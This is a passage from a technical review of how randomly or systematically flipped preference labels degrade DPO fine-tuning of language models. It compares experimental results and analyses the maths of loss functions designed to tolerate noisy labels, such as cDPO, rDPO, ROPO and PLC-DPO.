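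The experiment didn't test the curve that the suboptimality bounds suggest, a fixed maximum minus something proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$, but that curve is easy to distinguish from the logarithmic one. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 10,000 would bring 79% of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 on the $1/\sqrt{M}$ curve, compared with about half on the logarithmic curve. The close fit of the logarithmic curve therefore favours it. If that holds for trained policies too, the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule for extra data may be a poor guide to how much noisy labels harm training in practice. However, the experiment selected among responses from a fixed model, and its errors fell mostly on close calls, where a wrong label does little harm.

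## Experiments that flip labels in a fixed dataset

The theoretical bounds are too loose to show how much wrong labels harm a real network, so researchers measure the harm by flipping labels on purpose. They start with preference pairs whose labels they treat as correct, which come from either a gold reward model (a stronger model standing in for the truth) or a published dataset. They flip a chosen share of the labels, train a model on the result with DPO, and evaluate it against unflipped labels or with a judge. They usually report either a win rate or ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the better response the higher implicit reward.

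### The early reference result

Gao and colleagues ran the best-known label-flipping experiment. They fine-tuned T5-Large (770 million parameters) to summarize Reddit posts and, separately, to reply as a helpful assistant. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and they grouped these into four pairs. They used an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model to choose the winner of each pair and, after DPO training, to grade each model against its own starting point.

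The experiments corrupted the labels in three ways. The first was to flip labels at random. The second was to add ambiguity-driven errors, which fall mostly on pairs whose responses are close in quality. The third, meant to imitate an imperfect reward model, was to add an independent random error to each response's gold reward before comparing the two. Each kind of noise was tuned to produce flip rates from 5% to 50%, and each experiment was repeated five to ten times.

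Raising the flip rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the flip rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. At 45%, the trained model still beat the model it started from more than half the time. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, it did slightly worse than that model.

The win rate is almost certain to drop steeply as ε approaches 50%, because labels are random at that point and the win rate must be near 50%. A model that still wins 75% of comparisons at ε = 40% must therefore lose about 25 points by ε = 50%. The theory also predicts that each extra point of noise does more harm as ε grows.

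The paper's abstract reports the 30-point loss but omits that it occurs only at high noise. The figure badly overstates the effect of ten more points of noise on a dataset with 15% wrong labels.

Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of noise at the same ε and concluded that the rate matters more than the type. I would expect that result from their design even if the type did matter, because no kind of noise did much harm at low rates and the kinds become nearly the same at high rates. With ambiguity-driven noise on the summarization task, at an overall flip rate of 20%, a pair with a reward gap of 2 gets the wrong label 10% of the time and a pair with a gap of 0.5 gets it 36% of the time. At an overall rate of 45%, those figures are 44% and 48%. All three kinds also leave out systematic bias, because even the imitation reward model makes an independent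 error on every response instead of consistently favouring, say, long ones.

Two standard ways of restraining training did not reduce the damage. A stronger KL penalty (a higher β) sometimes added to it, and more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made results considerably worse.

Discarding pairs with a small gap in gold reward helped against the two kinds of noise that are concentrated in such pairs, even when it removed over half the data. It didn't help against random flips, which are just as common among the remaining pairs. But the filter relied on the gold reward model, and a developer who had such a model could relabel the data instead.

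### Milder and harsher curves

In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) flipped labels in Anthropic's HH dataset of assistant dialogues and trained the open model Pythia-2.8B on it. When 40% of the labels were flipped, ranking accuracy fell from 63.6% to 55.2%. Guessing scores 50%, so the model lost about 60% of its advantage over guessing. Its win rate against the dataset's preferred responses, with GPT-4 as judge, fell from 54.4% to 49.0%.

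*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports the smallest decline from flipped labels. The task was to write step-by-step plans for everyday goals such as seeing a movie. PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, labelled the training pairs, wrote the plans that the trained model's were compared with, and judged the comparisons. A smaller PaLM 2 model trained with DPO won 83.2% of comparisons without flips and 79.6% with 30% of labels flipped. It had won 47.7% before DPO, so the flips removed about a tenth of the improvement. Each figure comes from a single training run.

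Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, found much more damage. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback and averaged three runs at each flip rate. They compared the results with the same model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels. After two passes through the data, the win rate against that model fell from 50.0% with no flips to 34.5% with 30% of labels flipped.

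| Model and task | Measure | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, assistant dialogues | Ranking accuracy | 63.6% | 62.3% | 61.3% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| PaLM 2-XS, everyday plans | Win rate against PaLM 2-L | 83.2% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 79.6% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, general instructions | Win rate against DPO on unflipped labels | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% | not tested |

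Even with 30% of labels flipped, preference training probably made the Qwen model far better. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) introduced the test set-up that Luo and colleagues reused. In *PLC-DPO*'s tests, the starting model won 21.6% of comparisons against a model trained with one pass of DPO on unflipped labels. If win rates combine as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the starting model would win roughly 14% of comparisons against the two-pass opponent, whereas the model trained on flipped labels won 34.5%.

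### Flips can act like shorter training

Luo and colleagues also report results after a single pass over the data, which suggest how flips affect training. When DPO begins, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward gap is zero and every label has equal weight in the update. A wrong label then cancels a right one, and the average push towards better responses falls to (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε of its strength with clean labels, which is 0.4 at 30% flips. While the gaps stay small, a pass over flipped data should therefore have about the same effect as 1 − 2ε of a pass over clean data.

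Luo and colleagues don't make this calculation, but their eight plain-DPO results fit it remarkably well:

| Flip rate ε | Passes | Passes × (1 − 2ε) | Win rate | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 0.4 | 26.4% | 65.9% |
| 20% | 1 | 0.6 | 30.1% | 65.7% |
| 10% | 1 | 0.8 | 33.6% | 65.5% |
| 30% | 2 | 0.8 | 34.5% | 65.3% |
| 0% | 1 | 1.0 | 37.8% | 64.7% |
| 20% | 2 | 1.2 | 41.7% | 64.8% |
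| 10% | 2 | 1.6 | 45.9% | 65.5% |
| 0% | 2 | 2.0 | 50.0% | 66.7% |

The win rate rises steadily down the table. One pass with 10% of labels flipped and two passes with 30% flipped both amount to 0.8 clean passes, and their win rates are within a point of each other. Two passes with 20% flipped give a higher win rate than one pass with no labels flipped.

The ordering may also help explain why ranking accuracy after one pass was slightly higher with 30% flips than with none, a result for which Luo and colleagues give no reason. In the table, accuracy dips around one clean pass and then recovers, so the flipped runs may not have reached the dip yet. This explanation is tentative because the differences are small and come from one model on one dataset.

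Wu and colleagues saw the same slowing when they trained GPT-2-large to write positive movie reviews. Over one pass through the data, the KL divergence from the reference model grew more slowly with 10% of labels flipped than with none, and still more slowly with 30%.

If this account is right, part of the measured damage comes from unfinished training, and a developer could recover some of it by training for longer. The second pass helped at every flip rate Luo and colleagues tried, by 12 points at 10% flips and 8 points at 30%. Further passes will eventually stop helping, because once the network ranks most pairs correctly, the wrong labels produce much larger gradients than the right ones, and a large network can start to memorize the wrong labels. Two passes are too few to show when memorization begins.

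### Why the curves disagree

The choice of opponent accounts for some of the spread. The same decline in quality lowers a model's win rate less if it starts at 83% than if it starts at 50% against an equal opponent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the fall from 83.2% to 79.6% in the planning task is equivalent to a fall from 50% to 44%. This is still much smaller than the fall to 34.5% that Luo and colleagues measured.

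Training length probably explains more. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* trained models until their responses started to exceed a length limit or they reached a maximum number of steps, rather than for a fixed number of passes. An AI judge then picked the best of the last four saved models. A run slowed by flips could therefore train for longer, and the selection could avoid a bad final model. The task may also have been easy to learn. Most of its pairs compared a human's plan with one from PaLM 2-L, and DPO ranked such pairs with 94% accuracy. A model can easily learn a consistent difference between two writers even when many labels are wrong, just as well-separated clusters tolerated high flip rates in the theory.

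The experiments also used different values of β: 0.5 for Gao and colleagues, 0.1 in the main experiments of Wu and colleagues and in the planning task, and 0.01 for Luo and colleagues. At 0.01, the log probability ratios of two responses must differ by 100 for the implicit reward gap to reach 1, so wrong labels mostly cancel right ones throughout a short run. At 0.5, they only have to differ by 2, so training much sooner reaches the stage where wrong labels have a stronger effect than right ones. Changing β does not remove the problem. Gao and colleagues got no benefit from raising it, and when Wu and colleagues lowered it on the movie reviews, the model trained with 40% flips still did worse than the one trained on unflipped labels.

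The base models also differ in size and in what they have already learned about good responses. None of these experiments varies only the base model, so its contribution to the spread is unknown.

Then there is the noise that was in the data before anyone flipped anything. If a share ε₀ of the original labels is wrong and an experimenter flips a further share ε at random, the useful signal shrinks to

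$$(1-2\varepsilon_0)(1-2\varepsilon)$$

If 20% of a dataset's labels are already wrong (ε₀ = 20%), randomly flipping 40% of all labels leaves 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 of the signal, a true flip rate of 44%. Gao and colleagues avoided this by having the gold model label everything, so flipping 40% of the labels gives a true flip rate of 40% by that model's standard. Wu and colleagues take the success of noise-corrected losses on the HH dataset's unflipped labels as a sign that the dataset already contained errors. Wrong labels in the test set also make damage look smaller. If 20% of the HH test labels were wrong at random, the measured fall of 8.4 points in accuracy would correspond to a true fall of 14 points.

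### Which pairs get the wrong labels

Label errors that depend on content can do much more harm than random ones at the same ε, but they don't always. Luo and colleagues compared random flips with other patterns in simulations where the true preference is a known direction in a space of features, and measured the angle between that direction and the one DPO learned. With correct labels, the angle was about 9 degrees. Random flips raised it to 22 degrees, averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%. Flips that depended on an irrelevant feature with a skewed distribution raised the average to 34 degrees, and the angle was 58 degrees at a 40% flip rate. When the features followed a symmetric bell curve, flips tied to an irrelevant feature did no more harm than random ones.

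Label errors on easy pairs also make DPO less accurate. In another simulation, Luo and colleagues flipped 5 or 10% of all labels, choosing only pairs where one response was clearly better. DPO's angular error was 8.6 degrees, nearly double the 4.5 degrees with correct labels. Wrong labels distort the fit most on pairs like these. These simulations used a linear model with at most 50 features, and language models could respond differently. Still, the results make it hard to conclude from the T5 experiments that only the rate of wrong labels matters.

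### Do other offline losses cope better?

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between two responses grows, so it never reaches a point where a correctly ranked pair stops asking for more. IPO, a close relative, penalizes the squared distance between the gap $h$ in log probability ratios and a finite target $G$. With random flips the expected loss on a pair that everyone would label the same way is

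$$(1-\varepsilon)(h-G)^2 + \varepsilon(h+G)^2$$

which is smallest at $h = (1-2\varepsilon)G$. Flips therefore shrink IPO's gaps as well. Nothing in the formula makes IPO immune, though a finite target does limit how far it tries to separate any pair.

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) compared DPO and IPO with two other losses, KTO and CPO. KTO learns from responses marked individually as good or bad, and CPO drops the reference model and adds a term that makes the preferred response more likely. They trained a simple classifier on 500 labelled pairs, using a language model's internal activations, and had it relabel up to 50,000 more. On HH, its labels matched the originals only 57 to 62% of the time, and unlike random flips, its mistakes depended on the content of the responses.

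For each loss, they compared a model trained on the classifier's labels with one trained on the original labels and one trained on coin flips. Averaging their HH results over five models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and subtracting losses from wins gives these margins:

| Loss | Against the original labels | Against coin-flip labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −37 points | +3 points |
| CPO | −22 points | +6 points |
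| KTO | −15 points | +47 points |
| IPO | +23 points | +9 points |

DPO's performance fell most when the classifier's labels replaced the originals, while IPO did better on average with the classifier's labels. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that IPO tolerates noisy labels, and a small check with four human annotators on HH was consistent with the direction of the IPO result.

The paper's other datasets make that conclusion hard to believe. On Nectar and UltraFeedback, all five models did better when IPO used coin-flip labels than when it used the classifier's labels, by an average of 61 points. Coin-flip labels contain no preferences to learn and set IPO's average target gap to zero, so training on them should leave a model close to where it started. IPO training on the classifier's labels was therefore probably making the models worse, and IPO may look robust to bad labels because it gained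 little from good ones.

The evidence from random flips is mixed as well. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, IPO ranked 61.5% of pairs correctly with 30% of labels flipped, compared with 58.5% for DPO. But on MT-Bench, which grades written answers, IPO scored slightly higher than DPO without flips and lower with 40% flipped. The task can affect the comparison more than the flips do. With no added noise, IPO beat PaLM 2-L's responses 91% of the time on assistant dialogues, compared with 86% for DPO, but only 56% of the time on everyday plans, compared with 83% for DPO.

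### When noise seems to help

There is a respectable argument that a few flips could improve DPO. Since its loss rewards ever larger gaps, DPO can push a model too far from its starting point. If each label flips with probability ε, the expected loss on a pair becomes

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(h) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-h)$$

where $h$ is now the implicit reward gap. This is exactly the loss of conservative DPO, a variant that smooths the labels on purpose, and its best gap is finite. Random flips are in this sense a crude regularizer. The equivalence holds on average for fresh flips, but not for a fixed set of wrong labels that the network can memorize.

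The experiments give the argument little support. When Wu and colleagues applied conservative DPO to unflipped HH labels, ranking accuracy barely changed and the win rate fell from 54.4% to 51.5%. In Luo and colleagues' experiment with flipped labels, accuracy rose slightly after one pass, but the win rate fell from 37.8% to 26.4%. In the planning task, flipping 10% of the labels lowered performance by 0.1 points, so it did no detectable harm but brought no benefit.

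Some apparent gains from more label noise are probably due to chance. For two noise-corrected losses, Cho and colleagues measured win rates 6 and 10 points higher with 20% of labels flipped than with 10%. These results come from a single run on 80 prompts, and with so few prompts, the standard error of one win rate is about 5 points.

### The missing online comparison

All the training runs described here used a fixed set of pairs. Gao and colleagues expected their findings to carry over to PPO because it optimizes essentially the same objective, but they did not test this. The shared objective is weak grounds for that expectation, since much of the damage to DPO seems to depend on when training stops and how strongly each wrong label affects the updates. Both can differ in PPO, which trains a reward model and then a policy. The reward model might average out many of the flips before its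 scores are used to train the policy, or the policy might learn to produce responses that the damaged reward model scores far too highly. To tell which happens, an experimenter has to train DPO and a reward model on the same flipped labels, start both policies from the same point, and grade them with the same judge.

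## Tests of loss functions built to withstand wrong labels

DPO's loss treats every label as correct and gives the most weight to pairs where the label contradicts the model. Researchers have proposed many replacements, which differ mainly in what they assume about the errors. Some assume one flip rate for the whole dataset, some assume only that most labels are right, and some estimate a separate error probability for each pair.

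DPO's loss on a preference pair is $L(h) = -\log\sigma(h)$, where $h$ is the implicit reward gap in favour of the response labelled as better. If the label were flipped, the loss would be $L(-h) = L(h) + h$.

### Correcting for an average flip rate

Conservative DPO (cDPO) mixes the loss for the observed label with the loss for its opposite:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(h) + \varepsilon\,L(-h)$$

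cDPO uses label smoothing, a standard way to keep a classifier from becoming overconfident, but it doesn't undo flips. Suppose everyone prefers the same response and random errors then flip 20% of the labels. With unlimited data, plain DPO converges to a gap of 1.39. cDPO with ε = 20% converges to 0.75, because smoothing shrinks a gap that the flips have already shrunk. Plain DPO would reach the same gap at a flip rate of 32%.

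Robust DPO (rDPO), the corrected loss for which Chowdhury and colleagues proved their error bound, subtracts the opposite-label loss instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(h) - \varepsilon\,L(-h)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The subtraction makes random flips cancel on average. Take a pair whose correct label has gap $h$. The dataset contains that label with probability 1 − ε and the reversed one with probability ε, so the expected loss is

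$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)L(h) - \varepsilon L(-h)\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)L(-h) - \varepsilon L(h)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The two $L(-h)$ terms cancel, which leaves a numerator of $[(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2]\,L(h) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,L(h)$. The expected loss therefore equals the clean loss $L(h)$.

With ε = 20% and a gap of 2, the clean loss is 0.127. rDPO gives a correct label a loss of (0.8 × 0.127 − 0.2 × 2.127)/0.6 = −0.540 and a flipped label a loss of (0.8 × 2.127 − 0.2 × 0.127)/0.6 = 2.794. The average of the two, weighted at 80% and 20%, is 0.127, which equals the clean loss.

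The correction also increases variance. In the example, the two possible losses differ by 3.33, although the quantity they estimate is only 0.127. The standard deviation for one pair is 1.33, compared with 0.8 for plain DPO on the same flipped labels, and it reaches 4.9 at ε = 40%. The estimate is useful only when averaged over many pairs.

The negative loss is a separate problem. Substituting $L(-h) = L(h) + h$ gives a simpler form:

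$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = L(h) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,h$$

So rDPO is plain DPO plus a constant push toward the label. The loss has no lower limit and is already −3.3 at a gap of 10. A network that can memorize individual labels can keep lowering the loss by widening every gap, including those on flipped pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO pushes the model harder in the wrong direction on a flipped pair than DPO does, but they rely on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones.

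rDPO may behave much like plain DPO early in training and in short runs where the gaps stay small. When all gaps are zero, its gradient for every pair is DPO's gradient multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ε). Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, largely cancels a constant rescaling of the gradient.

### Limiting the pull of a single pair

A loss can also tolerate flips without an estimate of how many there are. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which $\ell(h) + \ell(-h)$ is a constant $K$. With random flips, the expected loss becomes

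$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(h) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-h) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(h) + \varepsilon K$$

SymPO works with any loss that flipped labels only rescale and shift by a constant. Neither change moves the loss's minimum. The sigmoid loss, $\ell(h) = \sigma(-h)$, has this property and never exceeds 1.

The drawback is that the loss ignores how strong a preference is, so on divisive prompts a narrow majority gets the same weight as a unanimous one. If 55% of people prefer a response, the sigmoid loss is lowest when the gap is infinite, just as it would be if 99% did. Nishimori and colleagues still prove that a correct ranking is enough for the trained policy to improve on the reference model.

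ROPO combines the sigmoid loss with DPO's. With $a$ for the parameter that sets the balance, the loss that Liang and colleagues use is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ROPO}} = \frac{4a}{(1+a)^2}\,L(h) + \frac{4a^2}{(1+a)^2}\,\sigma(-h)$$

They set $a$ = 14, so the sigmoid part dominates, and keep a little of DPO's loss because it leads to softer preferences. Differentiating each loss gives its pull on a pair, here with ε = 20% for cDPO and rDPO. A positive value means the loss widens the gap in the direction of the label.

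| Current gap in favour of the label | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

When the model strongly contradicts a label, DPO and rDPO update the model most, while the sigmoid loss barely changes it. The sigmoid loss therefore protects the model from flipped labels, but it also keeps correct labels from fixing the model's serious errors.

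Dr. DPO arrives at almost the same place by a different route. Wu and colleagues replace the average loss over $N$ pairs with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(h_i)^{1/\beta'}$$

The formula gives more weight to pairs whose labels are more likely under the model. If two labels have log-probabilities of −0.1 and −1.0, their relative weights are 1.42 and 0.58 at β′ = 1, and about 2 and 0 at β′ = 0.1. The formula reweights the data so that the labels look most likely, which is the best case for the model, although Wu and colleagues describe the method as preparing for the worst case. At the default β′ = 1, the loss is the negative logarithm of the average σ(h), so over a full dataset it has the same minimum as the sigmoid loss, and Dr. DPO and SymPO are more similar than their derivations suggest.

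*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) introduces DPO-PRO, which trains for a worst case. The method starts from an estimate $q$ of the chance that a judge prefers the first response. It lets the true chance differ from $q$ by up to $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ and trains on the value in that range that is least favourable to the model's current ranking. With ρ = 0.1 and a model that favours the first response, an estimate of 70% becomes 56%, while 99% becomes 96%. In effect, this is label smoothing that is stronger when $q$ is closer to 50%. With one yes-or-no label per pair, $q$ is 0 or 1, so the range has zero width and DPO-PRO reduces to plain DPO. To differ from plain DPO, it needs several votes per pair or a judge that reports probabilities.

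### Estimating which labels are wrong

Once the model has learned something about a pair, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the label is correct:

$$p = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(h)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(h) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-h)}$$

At ε = 20%, the probability that the label is correct is 80% when the gap is zero, 35% when it is −2 and 17% when it is −3. RE-PO, a method from 2026, uses such probabilities to split each pair's weight between the label and its reverse.

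Training with these weights is equivalent to minimizing $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(h) + \varepsilon\sigma(-h)]$, the exact negative log-likelihood of the flipped labels. Chowdhury and colleagues rejected this loss because its average over flips differs from the clean loss. That difference is in the loss's value, and with the right ε and unlimited data, its minimum is still at the clean gap. In theory, it therefore corrects the gaps as rDPO does. It also stays between 0.22 and 1.61 at ε = 20%, while rDPO's loss can fall without limit.

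PLC-DPO adds a third possibility, that a pair is a tie. Cho and colleagues standardize each gap by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. They turn the result into weights for a correct label, a flipped label and a tie, which add up to one. The training loss then mixes $L(h)$, $L(-h)$ and a penalty on large gaps in either direction. Training begins with plain DPO because the gaps carry little information at first, and the correction is strongest where one weight dominates.

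Because the method subtracts the average gap, when most gaps are positive, a pair on which the model mildly agrees with the label still falls below average and is counted as evidence of a flip. That may be why PLC-DPO assigns so much weight to flips. When Cho and colleagues corrupted 5% of UltraFeedback, choosing hard pairs, the flip weights averaged 26.5%, and with 30% corrupted they averaged 47.0%. Some original labels were surely wrong too, but probably not the fifth or so needed to explain these averages.

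RW-DPO avoids this centring. Luo and colleagues give each pair a reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and model the probability of the observed label as

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \big(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\tanh(h/2)$$

A weight of $w = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, ½ makes the pair uninformative, and 0 reverses the label. A penalty on low weights keeps $w$ at exactly 1 unless the model's preference differs strongly enough from the label. The penalty stops growing at some point, so it remains finite even for a full reversal. Luo and colleagues start from an ordinary DPO fit and alternate between updating the weights and the policy.

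FA-DPO predicts each pair's flip probability from observable features with a logistic regression, and Luo and colleagues note that it recovers the right preferences only if that model of the errors is correct. R3M, a method for reward models that also extends to DPO, adds a shift $\delta_i$ to each pair's reward gap and penalizes its size:

$$L(h_i + \delta_i) + c\,|\delta_i|$$

When R3M's shift for a pair is optimal, the pair's weight in DPO's gradient becomes the smaller of $\sigma(-h_i)$ and $c$, because the shift absorbs any excess over $c$. So although R3M estimates outliers, its effect on the model is to cap each pair's gradient weight.

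No method can identify every wrong label. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the true rewards would often fail when each pair has a single label. If flipped and correct labels are equally common, the best possible guess about whether a label was flipped is wrong 12% of the time when the true reward gap is 2, and 38% of the time when it is 0.5. Recovering every flip among $n$ pairs requires reward gaps of order log $n$. For 20,000 pairs that is about 10, which corresponds to a 99.995% preference, far stronger than the preferences in real data.

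### Who wins depends on who runs the test

Most of these methods rank first in their designers' own main tests. Results are more useful when someone else tests the method as a baseline, and rDPO has the longest record in such tests. These scores are for training with 40% of labels flipped. They are win rates, except for the movie reviews, which are scored by average sentiment on a scale with a maximum of 1.

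| Tested by | Model and task | DPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | GPT-2-large, positive movie reviews | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Wu and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B, assistant dialogues | 49.0% | 53.5% |
| Liang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Reddit summaries | 35.2% | 46.0% |
| Liang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, general instructions | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Nishimori and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, assistant dialogues | 79.6% | 79.7% |
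| Nishimori and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, general instructions | 55.5% | 55.2% |

Only the test by rDPO's designers, Chowdhury and colleagues, shows it removing all the damage from flipped labels, and their task was unusually easy. They dropped pairs with nearly equal sentiment, and each generated review could appear in up to three pairs, which gives flips a good chance to cancel out. Liang and colleagues tested two models on three datasets. rDPO beat plain DPO in all six combinations when they flipped 40% of the labels, by 0.5 to 10.8 points, but lost in all six when they added no flips. Nishimori and colleagues gave rDPO the exact flip rate, which developers don't know in practice, and found no gain. However, they trained for only one pass over the data, so rDPO and DPO may have made almost the same updates.

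cDPO's record is worse. With 40% of labels flipped, it lost to plain DPO in all three of Liang and colleagues' tests on Mistral-7B, once by 24 points. Yet it beat plain DPO in all three of their tests on Llama-2-7B, so its value seems to depend heavily on the base model or the training settings.

When Nishimori and colleagues tested the sigmoid loss on general instructions with 40% of the labels flipped, it won 60.7% of comparisons, against 55.5% for DPO and 58.4% for ROPO's loss without its other steps. But it already led DPO by 3.0 points with no added flips, more than half of its 5.2-point lead at 40%. Errors in the original labels may explain that early lead, or the loss may suit the task for reasons unrelated to errors. These win rates are averages over ten random seeds that varied only the generated responses, so they don't show how much a second training run would change the results.

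The full version of ROPO changes the loss and also drops the pairs with the highest loss, which were 20% of all pairs in the main experiments. For the prompts in those pairs, it samples new responses from the model and labels them as worse than the original responses. Liang and colleagues tested these parts separately for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, with 40% of labels flipped. DPO won 82.7% of comparisons, ROPO's loss alone 86.3%, the loss with filtering 88.1%, and the full method 87.7%.

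On Reddit summaries, with Llama-2-7B and 40% of the preference labels flipped, the full ROPO method had a win rate of 79.2%, against 35.2% for DPO. Much of that lead probably does not come from robustness to wrong labels, because ROPO was already 22 points ahead with no added flips. The judge compared each model's summaries with the ones the dataset marks as better, and ROPO's resampling step trains the model to favour the dataset's summaries over its own.

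In the test by Wu and colleagues, flipping 40% of the labels lowered Dr. DPO's ranking accuracy from 66.2% to 58.8% but raised its win rate from 56.7% to 61.7%. It is hard to see why corrupting the labels would improve the responses, so the win rates may be too noisy to support fine comparisons. Kim and colleagues found smaller benefits. At a flip rate of 30%, Dr. DPO beat DPO by 0.9 points with a reward model as judge and by 2.7 points with GPT-4o-mini.

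Cho and colleagues ran the largest comparison. They trained models on four datasets with several methods, using one fixed recipe per method. Testing on several sets of prompts gave 57 combinations of dataset, model and test. The first two columns of results compare each method with DPO trained on the same data, where 50% means no difference. The last column compares Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained with 30% of labels flipped, with DPO trained on unflipped labels.

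| Method | UltraFeedback, no added flips | All 57 combinations | 30% flips, 80 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.7% | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| ROPO | 59.6% | 46.7% | 56.9% |
| rDPO | at most 50.2% | 55.5% | 26.9% |
| Dr. DPO | at most 50.2% | 50.3% | 33.8% |
| RE-PO | at most 50.2% | 49.2% | 38.8% |

ROPO nearly ties for first place on UltraFeedback but comes last overall. The averages imply that it won about 39% of comparisons on the other three datasets, and in its worst combination it won 12.7%. A team that tested only on UltraFeedback would have found almost no difference between ROPO and PLC-DPO. rDPO shows no visible benefit on UltraFeedback but comes second overall. The column with flipped labels has no figure for plain DPO, so rDPO's 26.9% there can't be compared with making no correction.

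PLC-DPO is the most consistent method here, but its designers ran the comparison, and the size of its lead depends on the judge. With a reward model as judge, PLC-DPO on Qwen2.5-7B beat DPO in 61.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and 76.9% on the 80 Vicuna prompts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 200 of the AlpacaEval 2 responses and all the Vicuna ones, those win rates fell to 56.8% and 61.3%, and PLC-DPO led ROPO by a quarter of a point on AlpacaEval 2.

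Cho and colleagues tested PLC-DPO with parts removed. Its average win rate fell from 59.0% to 48.9% without the warm-up and gating, to 51.6% without label reversal, and by only 1.4 points without the tie option. So most of the benefit comes from reversing suspicious labels, and reversing them too early lowers the win rate. RW-DPO also reverses labels. In fine-tuning tests by Luo and colleagues, its win rate did not fall as the flip rate rose from 10% to 30%, and it stayed above that of DPO trained on clean labels. RW-DPO matched the strongest recent method they tested, and most of the labels it corrected had been flipped.

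The evidence for DPO-PRO is less convincing. Kim and colleagues trained the small model Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, using preference probabilities that they took from a reward model and partly reversed. They report that DPO-PRO beat its rivals at every noise level when a reward model was the judge, but in their own figures every version of DPO-PRO lost to both DPO and Dr. DPO at 30% noise. DPO-PRO did win at 60%, but most preferences point the wrong way at that level, so it may have won only because it learned the least from them.

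They also had Llama 3 (8B) write reward functions for a programme that schedules health calls to mothers. With 30% noise, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons, against 45.0% for DPO. Without noise, DPO-PRO won only 35.3%. Corrupted data apparently improved it by 29 points, which makes the measurement look doubtful, as with Dr. DPO.

### Wrong assumptions about the errors

rDPO needs a value for ε, which nobody knows for real data. The consequences of a wrong guess are lopsided. If the share of labels favouring a response is $P_\varepsilon$ after flips, and a developer assumes a flip rate of $\hat\varepsilon$, rDPO with unlimited data learns the preference

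$$\hat P = \frac{P_\varepsilon - \hat\varepsilon}{1 - 2\hat\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the clean preference is 90% and the true flip rate is 20%, so 74% of the labels favour the better response.

| Assumed flip rate | Preference that rDPO learns |
|---|---|
| 0% (plain DPO) | 74% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 25% | 98% |
| 30% | 110%, which is impossible |

With an assumed rate of 30%, the loss has no minimum, and training widens the gap until something else stops it. Assuming too low a rate only leaves part of the damage uncorrected. This fits the results of Chowdhury and colleagues, who tried assumed rates from 10% to 40% on Anthropic's dialogue data. The 10% rate worked best, even though common estimates of the error rate in such data are 20% to 40%.

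Liang and colleagues point out that rDPO tolerates noise only when the assumed noise rate is exactly right, and that cDPO does so only when the assumed rate is 50%, where it ignores the labels. Methods that don't assume a noise rate have settings that play a similar role, such as the share of pairs that ROPO discards or the threshold at which RW-DPO starts lowering a pair's weight.

Errors that depend on the pair are harder to handle, because the corrections can make the distortion worse. For example, the annotators described earlier reverse 60% of the labels when the worse response is longer, which turns an 80% preference for the better response into 44%. If the average flip rate across the dataset is 20%, rDPO lowers the 44% to 40%. The sigmoid loss distorts the preference even more, because it turns anything below 50% into a certainty in favour of the longer, worse response.

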